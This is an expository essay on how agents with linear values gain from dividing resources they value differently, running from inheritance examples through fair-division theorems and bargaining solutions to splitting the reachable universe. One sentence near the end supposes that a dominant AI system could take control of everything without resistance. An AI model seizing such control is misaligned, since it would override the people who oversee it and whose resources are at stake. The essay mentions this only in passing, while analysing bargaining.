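# Gains from dividing resources between agents who value different places, times and kinds of matter

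## How can a division benefit both sides if neither has diminishing returns?

Gains from trade arise when an exchange leaves each party better off by its own standards. If two children would each rather eat the other's packed lunch, they can swap and both be better off, even though there is no more food than before. Ord (2015) uses this example in *Moral Trade* as the simplest case of a gain from different tastes. Rivals who want the same stock of resources can sometimes gain in this way too, by dividing the stock instead of fighting over it.

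In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems. The two movements race to control the first artificial general intelligence, because the winner could decide how to use everything within humanity's reach, including distant galaxies. If both sides are equally likely to win this winner-take-all contest, each can expect on average half of what it wants. A side's fallback is what it expects to get without an agreement, and it has no reason to accept a division that it values less. A division is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off.

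People usually explain the appeal of a peaceful division by diminishing returns, or curvature, but this explanation fails for agents whose values are linear in resources. Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. Half a fortune buys most of the comfort that a whole one would, so a sensible person prefers a certain half to a coin toss for everything. If an agent's values are linear, each further unit of the same resource is worth as much as the first. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may have such values, and so may an egoist who thinks 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000.

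Linear values may be uncommon today, but they could matter a great deal when the resources to be divided are very large. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that enormously rich people would soon satisfy their wants with steeply diminishing returns. They would then spend most of their remaining wealth on the wants whose returns diminish most slowly.

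### An estate with two parts

Suppose two heirs, Mara and Jonas, go to court over an estate made up of a forest and a lake. The court will give everything to one of them, each has a 50% chance of winning, and for now the lawsuit costs nothing. Both heirs have linear preferences, so the last hectare of forest is worth as much to each of them as the first, and the same is true of the lake.

To compare the possible outcomes, we need each heir's value measure, a function that gives each part of the stock the fraction of the whole's value that the heir places on it. The fractions add up to 1. A score of 0.8 for Mara means that she gets 80% of the value she would get by winning everything. We can't tell from value measures whether the estate would make Mara happier than Jonas.

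The table below shows scores for three outcomes. In the two columns headed "same weights", each heir puts 0.6 of the value on the forest and 0.4 on the lake. In the columns headed "different weights", Mara puts 0.8 on the forest and 0.2 on the lake, and Jonas does the reverse.

| Outcome | Mara, same weights | Jonas, same weights | Mara, different weights | Jonas, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
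| 50% chance of the whole estate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of the forest and half of the lake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forest to Mara, lake to Jonas | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If Mara and Jonas have the same weights, a guaranteed half of everything is worth as much to each of them as an even chance of everything. No other division benefits both, because their scores always add up to 1. Mara can reach 0.6 by taking the forest, but that leaves Jonas with 0.4, which is below his fallback. Tomasik makes the same point in a footnote about two imaginary factions, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If both value resources linearly, they are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third and a contest at the same odds.

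Because the heirs weight the forest and the lake differently, both can get well over half of what they want. Suppose they start from an equal split and then swap. Mara gives Jonas her half of the lake, which is worth 0.1 to her and 0.4 to him. He gives her his half of the forest, which is worth 0.1 to him and 0.4 to her. Each gives up 0.1 and receives 0.4, so each goes from 0.5 to 0.8. This gain doesn't depend on diminishing returns, since Mara values each hectare of forest the same however much she already has.

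Both heirs can gain even if they prefer the same part. Suppose Mara values the forest at 0.9 and the lake at 0.1, while Jonas values the forest at 0.6 and the lake at 0.4. If Jonas takes the lake and a third of the forest, he gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and Mara's two thirds of the forest are also worth 0.6 to her. This works because Mara values the forest nine times as much as the lake and Jonas only one and a half times as much. The more the two value measures differ, the larger the total gain.

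On a graph with Mara's score on one axis and Jonas's on the other, lawsuits at different odds trace a straight line from the point where Mara wins everything to the point where Jonas does. Ord notes that lotteries between two options always trace a straight line when both parties are risk-neutral, as linear parties are. If the heirs weigh the estate alike, every division falls on that line. If Mara's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and Jonas's are the reverse, the efficient divisions bulge outwards from the line and pass through the point where both score 0.8.

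Both sides still have a reason to bargain when their odds of winning are unequal, but they start from different positions. Tomasik suggests treating a linear party with a probability *p* of winning as if it already held a fraction *p* of each resource. If Mara had a 20% chance in court, she would in effect start with a fifth of the forest and a fifth of the lake, and Jonas with the rest. With the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, they could agree that she takes three quarters of the forest and he takes everything else. Her score would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and his from 0.8 to 0.85.

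All this arithmetic assumes that the heirs can divide each part as finely as they like, that each heir values a share at the sum of the values of its parts, and that neither heir minds what the other does with their share.

### Avoided costs, curvature and relative values

Real lawsuits are expensive and real wars far more so, which gives both sides a separate reason to settle. The standard treatment is the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which models war as a costly lottery. Side A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured against the value of the prize. If each side's utility is linear in its share, both prefer fighting less than any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or fight over it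 at even odds, and fighting costs each $20. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both gain from any split that leaves each with more than $30.

If the costs fall to zero, the range of settlements shrinks to the single point *p*. At even odds, a linear player is then indifferent between $50 and the fight, just like the heirs with the same weights. The players cannot gain from differing relative values, because Fearon represents the dispute as one line from 0 to 1, such as the proportion of a territory that A controls. He notes that most real disputes have many dimensions and that states can link issues, but he uses linkage to explain how states could divide a prize that looks indivisible and does not count it as a separate source of gain.

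Diminishing returns make both sides risk-averse, and Fearon also points out that two risk-averse sides will always have some settlement they both prefer to the gamble, even when fighting wastes nothing. If Mara's satisfaction grew with the square root of her share, a guaranteed half of the estate would give her 0.71 of the value of the whole, against 0.5 for the coin toss. The effect can be much stronger when the stock is vast. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article on how a great expansion of resources could weaken the incentives for conflict, recommends a logarithmic scale for large quantities, on which every doubling is worth the same. On that scale, a party that has one unit today and could win a million would get about 95% of the possible improvement from half a million. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. A tiny share of the stock would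 satisfy her almost completely, so she has the same reason to accept a compromise as a homeowner has to buy insurance.

Agents can also have increasing returns. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it would rather take an even chance of getting everything. He thinks such agents are rare. Agents with linear values have no reason either to insure or to gamble, so the linear case tests whether anything other than diminishing returns can make a division worthwhile.

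Both sides can gain if they differ in how much they value some resources relative to others, which is the only source of gain considered here. Tomasik distinguishes it from diminishing returns when he describes compromise as a kind of market. Risk-neutral factions gain by trading what each values less for what it values more, such as planets for stars, and risk-averse factions also gain from the reduced uncertainty.

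The distinction is easy to miss in concrete cases, including Tomasik's own. His animal welfarists propose to remove 60% of wild-animal suffering, starting with the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They also offer to keep some copies of everything. He supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory, so each side gets 60% of what it wants for certain, instead of the expected 50% from the race. Tomasik attributes the gain to diminishing returns, since each side can satisfy its most important concerns first.

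Part of the gain probably does come from diminishing returns, since a few copies of a species may satisfy most of the ecologists' wish for diversity. But ecologists whose values were strictly linear in both elephants and termites could accept much the same bargain, because the welfarists would give way on the elephants and the ecologists on the termites. Anyone who can take their favourite parts of a mixed stock first gets diminishing returns from controlling more of it, even if the returns to each part never diminish.

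### Moral trade and the differences that could last

Ord gave the fullest early account of the general idea of exchange between people with different values. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares above all about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. Without changing their views, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause in exchange for a slight inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

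In another of Ord's examples, the gain comes from avoiding a contest. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two donations would have cancelled out, they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a cause they both support. This is closer to Fearon's avoided war than to the forest and the lake.

Ord's definition also excludes exchanges based on different needs. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign, that is ordinary trade, whatever their directors believe. Dividing a stock of resources between parties who value its parts differently is therefore moral trade only when those values come from moral views, although the arithmetic is the same when they come from selfish ones.

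Whether such divisions matter in the long run depends on whether the differences behind them would survive. Some reasons for trade might not. Investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent advice would make such disagreements less common. They list four reasons that could remain even in a technologically mature society:

- Groups may value different natural resources. Some might want star systems with rocky planets to live on, and others might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
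- They may value different locations, for instance our own solar system over distant galaxies, while others are indifferent.
- They may have different rates of pure time preference. Some might want tradeable goods soon, perhaps to benefit people now alive, and others might not care when they get them.
- They may have different attitudes to risks that no technology can remove. It might be impossible to know, for example, whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

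Two parties may value kinds of resource, places or times differently. A stock can be divided into parts by any of these, and a value measure can assign weights to planets, regions or centuries as easily as to a forest and a lake. Attitudes to risk do not fit this pattern. Two linear parties who agree on the odds both value a 50% chance of a galaxy at half a galaxy, so they can differ about risk only if at least one of them is not linear.

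Two equally matched parties with linear values can each at most double their value by trading. Each starts from a fallback of 0.5, and neither can get more than 1, even if they want entirely separate parts. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the same limit for two traders with linear values. Far larger gains are possible, but they require many people who share a goal. In Forethought's example, a million people each value a common good a thousandth as much as their private projects. If all of them switch to the common good, each gets a million times as much of it, and so a thousand times the value.

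MacAskill and Moorhouse think mutual gains are especially unlikely if the prevailing views are linear and do not discount the future. This is less of an objection to the example of the forest and the lake than it might seem. A party that does not discount has no reason of its own to give up more for early resources. If both parties are also indifferent to location, and can turn any kind of matter into what they want about as efficiently as each other, then both will weigh each part of the stock by how much it can produce. Their value measures will coincide, like those of the heirs with the same weights. Mutual gains then fail because the weights are the same, and linearity only removes the diminishing returns that would otherwise have made gains possible.

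The remaining option for such parties is a hybrid good, a single use of a resource that serves two sets of values at once, such as a society both blissful enough for hedonists and wise enough for people who prize wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that one use of resources would often be close to the best possible on two demanding views. They also point out that similar values can make a bargain harder. Two people who value worship but serve different gods want the same things for incompatible purposes, and either would probably bargain more easily with an environmentalist.

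## How much can two parties gain when they value the parts differently?

Mara and Jonas could each reach 0.8 because they weighted the forest and the lake in opposite ways. That gain was easy to see with only two parts, but even for a stock with many parts, a single number, the value difference *d*, determines within a narrow range how much both sides can gain.

To calculate *d*, number the parts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the fraction of the total value that Mara puts on part *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> the fraction that Jonas puts on it. Then take the gap between the two fractions for every part, add up the gaps and halve the result:

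*d* = ½ × (|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| + …)

The vertical bars mean that each gap counts as positive, whichever heir puts more weight on the part. Each heir's weights add up to 1, so if Mara puts more than Jonas on some parts, she puts the same amount less on others. The sum includes both differences, so the formula halves it. When Mara's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and Jonas's are the reverse, both gaps are 0.6, so *d* is 0.6. In the earlier example where both heirs preferred the forest, one had weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.6 and 0.4, so *d* is 0.3.

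### Any difference is enough for some gain

Mathematicians study this kind of problem as cake-cutting, where the "cake" is any resource that people can divide as finely as they like and whose parts they may value unequally. *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2023) gives an example much like the forest and the lake. A farmer and a coal factory owner inherit land that is partly fertile and partly suited to mining.

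Dubins and Spanier proved in 1961 that if *n* people share a cake and at least two of them have different value measures, then some division gives every person more than 1/*n* of the total value, by their own measure. No division does this when all the measures are identical, as in the example of the heirs with the same weights.

The theorem covers everyone, even people with the same weights. Suppose a third heir, Priya, has the same weights as Mara, 0.8 on the forest and 0.2 on the lake. Mara and Priya could each take half of the forest and two ninths of the lake, and Jonas could take the remaining five ninths of the lake. All three would then score 0.44, compared with 0.33 from an equal split. Mara and Priya have nothing to trade with each other, but they both benefit because Jonas, who values the forest little, gives up his third of it for only two ninths more of the lake.

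### How large the gain can be

Dubins and Spanier's theorem gives no indication of how much more than 1/*n* people can get. Elton, Hill and Kertz (1986), in *Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities for Nonatomic Probability Measures*, answered this with two quantities. The first is the best guaranteed share, *v*\*, which is the largest share that a single division can give to everybody at once. The second is *M*, the total of everyone's scores when each part goes to whoever values it most. *M* is 1 if all the value measures are the same, and *n* if no two people want any of the same parts. The theorem is:

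1/(*n* + 1 − *M*) ≤ *v*\* ≤ *M*/*n*

Dubins and Spanier's result follows immediately. If any two measures differ, *M* is greater than 1, so the left-hand side is greater than 1/*n*.

For two people, *M* is simply 1 + *d*. The larger of any two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. For 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, the average is 0.5 and half the gap is 0.3, which makes 0.8. To get *M*, we add up the larger of *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> for every part. The averages add up to 1, because each heir's fractions do, and the half-gaps add up to *d*. With *n* = 2 and *M* = 1 + *d*, the theorem becomes:

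1/(2 − *d*) ≤ *v*\* ≤ (1 + *d*)/2

The two scores add up to at most 1 + *d* in any division, so the lower score is at most (1 + *d*)/2.

The lower limit is harder to prove for *n* people, and Elton and his colleagues needed many pages for it. Legut (1988), in *Inequalities for α-Optimal Partitioning of a Measurable Space*, found a much shorter proof, which is simple for two people. Each part first goes to whichever heir values it more. If Mara does at least as well as Jonas and scores *p*, Jonas scores 1 + *d* − *p*. Mara then gives Jonas the same fraction of everything she holds, just large enough to make their scores equal. A little algebra shows that each ends up with *p*/(2*p* − *d*). This number gets smaller as *p* gets larger, but *p* can't be more than 1, so the heirs always get at least 1/(2 − *d*) each.

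The two limits are never more than 0.09 apart. When *d* is 0.6, they are 0.71 and 0.8, and Mara and Jonas reached the upper one. When *d* is 0.3, they are 0.59 and 0.65, and the heirs got 0.6 each.

Whether a pair ends up near the upper or the lower limit depends on how evenly the two sides can make concessions that matter little to them. Elton and colleagues give examples of both extremes. The upper limit applies if each side has a favourite part that is worth *d* to it and nothing to the other, and the two value everything else alike. Each takes its favourite and half of the rest. The lower limit applies if Mara wants only the forest, while Jonas puts 1 − *d* on the forest and *d* on the lake. Mara loses nothing by giving up the lake, but anything Jonas can offer her in return is a loss to him. If *d* is 0.5, each side gets 0.75 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

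The upper limit is ½(1 + *d*), where ½ is each party's fallback, so *d* is also the largest proportional gain that two evenly matched parties can both make. If *d* is 0.3, they can always both improve on a fight by at least 17%, but they can't both improve on it by more than 30%.

Elton and his colleagues also connect the best guaranteed share to a problem in statistics. Suppose someone picks a random spot on the estate, using either Mara's value measure or Jonas's as the probabilities, and you have to guess whose measure it was. With the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, your best strategy is to guess Mara if the spot is in the forest and Jonas if it is in the lake, which is right 80% of the time whichever measure was used. In general, the best success rate you can guarantee is exactly *v*\*. Two parties can therefore gain more from a division when it is easier to tell from one random spot whose measure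 was used.

### Ranking the parts by the ratio of their values

One way to divide many parts efficiently is to rank them by the ratio of Mara's value to Jonas's, *a*<sub>i</sub>/*b*<sub>i</sub>, from highest to lowest, and cut the list at any point, through the middle of a part if necessary. Mara gets everything above the cut and Jonas gets everything below it. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that every such cut is efficient. The procedure is a method of fair division that Brams and Taylor devised and that people have used in divorce settlements.

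The proof works by looking for a swap that benefits both people. Suppose Jonas holds a part worth 0.3 to Mara and 0.1 to him, a ratio of 3, while Mara holds a part worth 0.2 to each of them, a ratio of 1. This breaks the rule, because Jonas has the part with the higher ratio. If they swap, each gains 0.1. Whenever a division breaks the rule, some swap will benefit both, though they may have to trade fractions of parts. If the division follows the rule, no such swap exists. Even giving Mara the whole estate is efficient, since any change would make her worse off.

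Moving the cut down the list raises Mara's score and lowers Jonas's. With each step, Jonas loses more for every unit that Mara gains, so the efficient divisions form a curve that bulges outwards. The best guaranteed share comes from the cut that makes the two scores equal. In an example from *Fair division with divisible and indivisible items* (2016), Ann gets a cottage and five sixths of a retirement account. Ben gets the house, a portfolio, some other property and the last sixth of the account. Each values their own share at 56.67% of the total.

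The same method works when value changes gradually from place to place. Elton and his colleagues work out a case that we can picture as a one-kilometre strip of land. Mara values every metre equally, while Jonas values each metre in proportion to its distance from the western end. The ratio of her value to his falls steadily from west to east, so Mara should take the western piece. Cutting the strip at 618 metres makes their scores equal, with each getting 0.618 of the total value by their own measure. Here *d* is 0.25, and the limits are 0.571 and 0.625.

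Two cases with the same *d* can have slightly different best guaranteed shares. In Legut's example, *d* is also 0.25, but Jonas puts half of his value on one quarter of the strip and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, so the best guaranteed share is 0.6.

### From a ratio of 100 to 1 to a ratio of 2 to 1

Suppose one side values all the resources near Earth 100 times as much as all the resources in distant galaxies, and the other side does the reverse. The first side's weights are 100/101 on the near resources and 1/101 on the far ones. The two sides' weights differ by 99/101 on each part, so *d* is 99/101, or about 0.98. The ratio of the first side's value to the second's is 100 for the near resources and 1/100 for the far ones. If they cut the list between the two parts, each side gets the part it prefers and scores 100/101, or about 0.99, instead of the 0.5 it could expect from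 a fight.

If each side values its favourite part only twice as much as the other, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and *d* is 1/3. The same division then gives each side 2/3, which is a third more than the fight was worth. With the ratio of 100 to 1, each side got nearly twice what the fight was worth.

When two parties have opposite preferences with a ratio of *r* to 1, each scores *r*/(*r* + 1) and *d* is (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). The table shows how the gain grows with *r*.

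| Value of favourite part relative to the other | Value difference *d* | Score for each side | Gain over an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 98% |

A ratio of 10 to 1 already gives most of the possible gain. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 adds only 0.08 to each side's score, because no one can score more than 1. So it matters much more whether the true ratio is 2 or 10 than whether it is 50 or 500.

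A strong preference on one side produces a much smaller gain if the other side doesn't have the opposite preference. Suppose the first side still values near resources 100 times as much as far ones, but the second side values the two equally. The best guaranteed share is then about 0.66. If the second side also prefers near resources, by 50 to 1, then *d* is less than 0.01 and there is almost nothing to gain, because both sides strongly prefer the same resources.

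### Which efficient division would they choose?

There are usually many efficient divisions that both sides prefer to a fight, and the ratio rule doesn't determine which one they should pick. Economists have proposed several ways to pick one, which they call bargaining solutions. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, made a few general assumptions about what rational bargainers would accept and proved that only one solution satisfies them all. Under that solution, the two sides take the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

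Nash illustrated this with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. The table lists their goods in order of the ratio of Bill's value to Jack's. Each man's values are in his own arbitrary units, but the choice of units doesn't affect the order.

| Good | First owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Ratio | Owner after the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 10 | Bill |
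| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 4 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 4 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 3 | Bill |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 2 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Jack |

Nash's solution cuts the list between the knife and the ball. Bill gains 12 of his units and Jack gains 5 of his. The product of these gains is 60, and no other bargain gives a higher one. Bill's share of the value he places on all nine goods rises from 35% to 71%, and Jack's rises from 38% to 69%.

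The main rival to this solution comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), who start from different assumptions in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their solution is the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum gain, which is the most it could gain if the other side got only its fallback.

If the two sides are equally likely to win a fight, both solutions give the simple swap in the 100-to-1 example, and each side gains 0.49 over its fallback. If the side with the near resources also took 1% of the far ones, it would gain about 0.0001 and the other side would lose about 0.01, so the product of the gains would fall. The swap is therefore Nash's solution. The most that either side could gain is 0.495, by taking all of its favourite part and just under half of the other. Because this maximum is the same for both sides, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution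 requires equal gains, and the swap is the only efficient division that provides them.

This agreement is no evidence that either solution is right in general. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) lists efficiency and symmetry among the mostly undisputed requirements for a bargaining solution. Symmetry means that swapping the names of the two sides should not change the result. When the two sides have exactly opposite preferences and equal fallbacks, only one efficient outcome treats them alike, so any solution that meets both requirements must choose it. The same is true when the ratio is 2 to 1.

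The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ when the situation is lopsided. Steinerberger calculates by how much, and an estate can illustrate his most extreme case. Suppose Mara values the forest and the lake equally, Jonas wants only the forest, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The Nash solution gives Jonas the whole forest and Mara the lake, so he scores 1 and she scores 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Mara a third of the forest as well as the lake, and both score 0.67. If their fallback were an even chance of winning the whole estate in court, the two solutions would give the same division, with 0.625 for Mara and 0.75 for Jonas. A change in the fallback, for instance because one side is stronger, can therefore change the division a good deal.

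Maximising the sum of the scores, which means giving each part to whoever values it most, can leave one side far below its fallback. Suppose that Mara wants only the forest, while Jonas puts 0.99 on the forest and 0.01 on the lake. The sum is largest when Mara gets the whole forest and Jonas gets the lake, but this gives Mara 1 and Jonas only 0.01, so Jonas would rather go to court. Steinerberger uses a case of this form to show how far the sum-maximising solution can be from the other two, both of which would give each side about half.

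### What the formulas assume

These results depend on the same assumptions as the arithmetic for the two heirs. A share may not be worth the sum of its parts if some parts are useful only together. If the forest needs water from the lake, Mara may lose much more than 0.2 by giving up the lake, and a swap that looks good when each part is valued separately could leave her worse off.

The gains also depend on how finely the parties can divide things. In the example where both heirs preferred the forest, they got 0.6 each only because Jonas could take a third of it. If the forest were a house that couldn't be divided, they could use a lottery instead. Jonas would get the lake for certain and a one-in-three chance of the house, which gives both heirs an expected score of 0.6. Elton and his colleagues prove that their lower and upper limits still hold for the expected scores when people allocate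 indivisible objects by lottery. Parties with linear values lose nothing by using a lottery instead of dividing the objects.

Two parties can also fail to gain if each needs a single unbroken piece. Suppose a strip of land has three equal fields. Mara values each outer field at 0.45 and the middle one at 0.1, while Jonas values the middle field at 0.8 and each outer one at 0.1. If he takes the middle field and she takes the other two, he gets 0.8 and she gets 0.9. But with only one cut, they can't both get more than half, because they agree that the midpoint of the strip divides its value equally. Jankó and colleagues show that two people who each put some value on every stretch of land can both gain from a single cut only if they disagree about which point divides the land's value in half.

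The formulas also require each party to care only about its own share. Nash similarly assumes that neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If Jonas hated what Mara planned to do with the forest, his score would depend on her share as well as his own, and the formulas would overstate his gain.

Finally, the parties need to know each other's value measures, and both have a motive to misstate their own. Suppose Mara gives the forest a weight of 0.8 and the lake 0.2, Jonas does the reverse, and they ask a mediator to find the cut that gives them equal scores. Mara reports her weights truthfully, but Jonas pretends his are almost the same as hers, reporting 0.79 for the forest and 0.21 for the lake. The mediator gives him the lake and 37% of the forest as compensation. By his true values, Jonas now scores 0.87 instead of 0.8, while Mara's score falls from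 0.8 to 0.50, hardly better than going to court.

Aziz and colleagues show that this kind of mimicry is nearly stable under the mediator's procedure. If Mara is truthful and Jonas copies her closely enough, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their report. They also find that, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, there are exactly stable outcomes that are efficient by the parties' true values and keep at least three quarters of the total score that honest reports would have produced. But the gains may go mostly to one side. More generally, *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) reports that if people misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them, no procedure can give everyone more than 1/*n* in every case where such a division exists.

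## What if one party cares about Earth and the other about distant regions?

Earth is such a small part of what a spacefaring civilisation could reach that a party interested only in the quantity of resources would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. If the other party cares mainly about Earth, giving it Earth and giving the first party the distant regions could get both of them nearly everything they want. The size of the gain depends on why the second party cares about Earth and whether the first party needs Earth's surroundings to get started.

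### How much of the reachable universe is near Earth?

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe people could ever affect. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so under the standard cosmological model, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach anything beyond 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls the sphere within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe.

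The table below uses Ord's figures for starlight. Earth's figure is the sunlight that falls on the planet. The last column compares masses and is much rougher. It assumes that the average star has half the mass of the Sun and that 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars are within reach, which is the number our radio signals will ever pass according to Gott and colleagues' *A Map of the Universe* (2005).

| Region | Starlight (watts) | Fraction of all reachable starlight | Mass as a fraction of the mass of all reachable stars |
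|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−27</sup> |
| Solar system | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>−21</sup> |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 1 | 1 |

The Milky Way therefore supplies about a billionth of the starlight, and the solar system supplies about a hundred-billionth of the Milky Way's share. Spacecraft slower than light would reach fewer galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion bright galaxies, and probes launched at 50% could reach about 116 million. Even at the lower speed, the Milky Way would be less than one in 100 million of the reachable galaxies.

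Delay slowly reduces the number of galaxies within reach. Each year, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year and about three galaxies move out of reach, a loss of one part in 5 billion. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would remain within reach. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

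These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Recent observations cast some doubt on this. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found what they consider compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. One of their models favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse, which Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes as a remote possibility. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either.

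The apparent change could still be an illusion. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy is constant on average. Because matter was unevenly distributed, one of the 20 would have measured a change much like the one astronomers now report. If dark energy does fade enough, the expansion will stop accelerating and there will be no fixed limit on how many galaxies people can reach. Delay would then matter less and Earth would be an even smaller part of the whole, whereas a collapse would impose a deadline.

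### One utopia in the Milky Way and another everywhere else

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia. The utilitarians settle all the other galaxies and use them to produce as much wellbeing as possible. Each group gets a future very close to the best by its own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible if the same total stock of resources can almost fully satisfy both.

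They add that this could work even if one group were much smaller than the other. Suppose the utilitarians have only 1% of the power, and so in effect start with 1% of every galaxy, while the majority has linear values and puts 0.999 of the total value on the Milky Way and 0.001 on everything else. The utilitarians trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies. The majority's score rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and the utilitarians' score rises from 0.01 to almost 1, whereas evenly matched parties can at most double their scores.

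This depends on the majority caring very little about the other galaxies. If it placed 0.02 of its value on them instead of 0.001, giving them all up would leave it with 0.98, which is below its fallback of 0.99, so it would have to keep at least half of them. In general, a strong party will give up everything outside its favourite region only if the share of value it places there is smaller than the weak party's share of power.

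Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) develops a similar idea in more detail. Nardo divides values into mundane ones, such as enjoying parties and raising children, and exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern nearby resources, while exotic values mostly concern distant ones. In a stratified utopia, the cosmos is divided into shells around Earth. The innermost shell is much like the present world, but without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. In the next shells out, people live for centuries. Beyond those, they have partly mechanical bodies, and further out still they live in simulated worlds. The outermost shell contains whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies our idealised values, perhaps with no conscious beings. Since most people hold values of both kinds, Nardo thinks the arrangement could settle conflicts within a person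 as well as between groups.

Nardo gives something like this outcome a probability of about 5%, based on four premises:

- Efficient allocation (75%): resources go to the values that care about them most.
- Value composition (50%): mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens.
- Resource compatibility (45%): at that time, they still want different resources.
- Persistence (30%): the allocation lasts once it is in place.

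Multiplying the four numbers gives 5%. Nardo calls this naive, and it is correct only if each number was estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. The first three premises alone would give 17%, so the most doubtful premise is that the division would last.

Nardo supports the first premise by describing several ways values might come to divide the cosmos, including markets, bargaining, war and rule by one person with mixed values. The bargaining example uses the same 100-to-1 preferences that gave each side a score of 0.99. War is the least convincing case. Nardo expects each side to spend its forces on the resources it values most, so the side with mundane values would hold Earth and the side with exotic values would hold the distant galaxies. One reader replied that a war would probably end with one winner in permanent control of everything. That seems more likely if one side is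 much stronger. Nardo's argument requires both sides to survive long enough to defend what they care about, but a dominant AI system, for example, might face no such resistance.

The same reader complained that the essay starts from an attractive future and then looks for arguments that it will happen. In the reply, Nardo accepted this criticism and put the probability at 5–10%.

The reader's other main objection was that some people's utopias are terrible by other people's standards. One person may think the natural world is full of horrific suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture. Nardo answered that people who want to end suffering in nature usually care about its scale, and so would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This is plausible for most of them, but Nardo has no solution for someone who only wants to end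 suffering on Earth, or for people who want incompatible buildings on the same sacred site.

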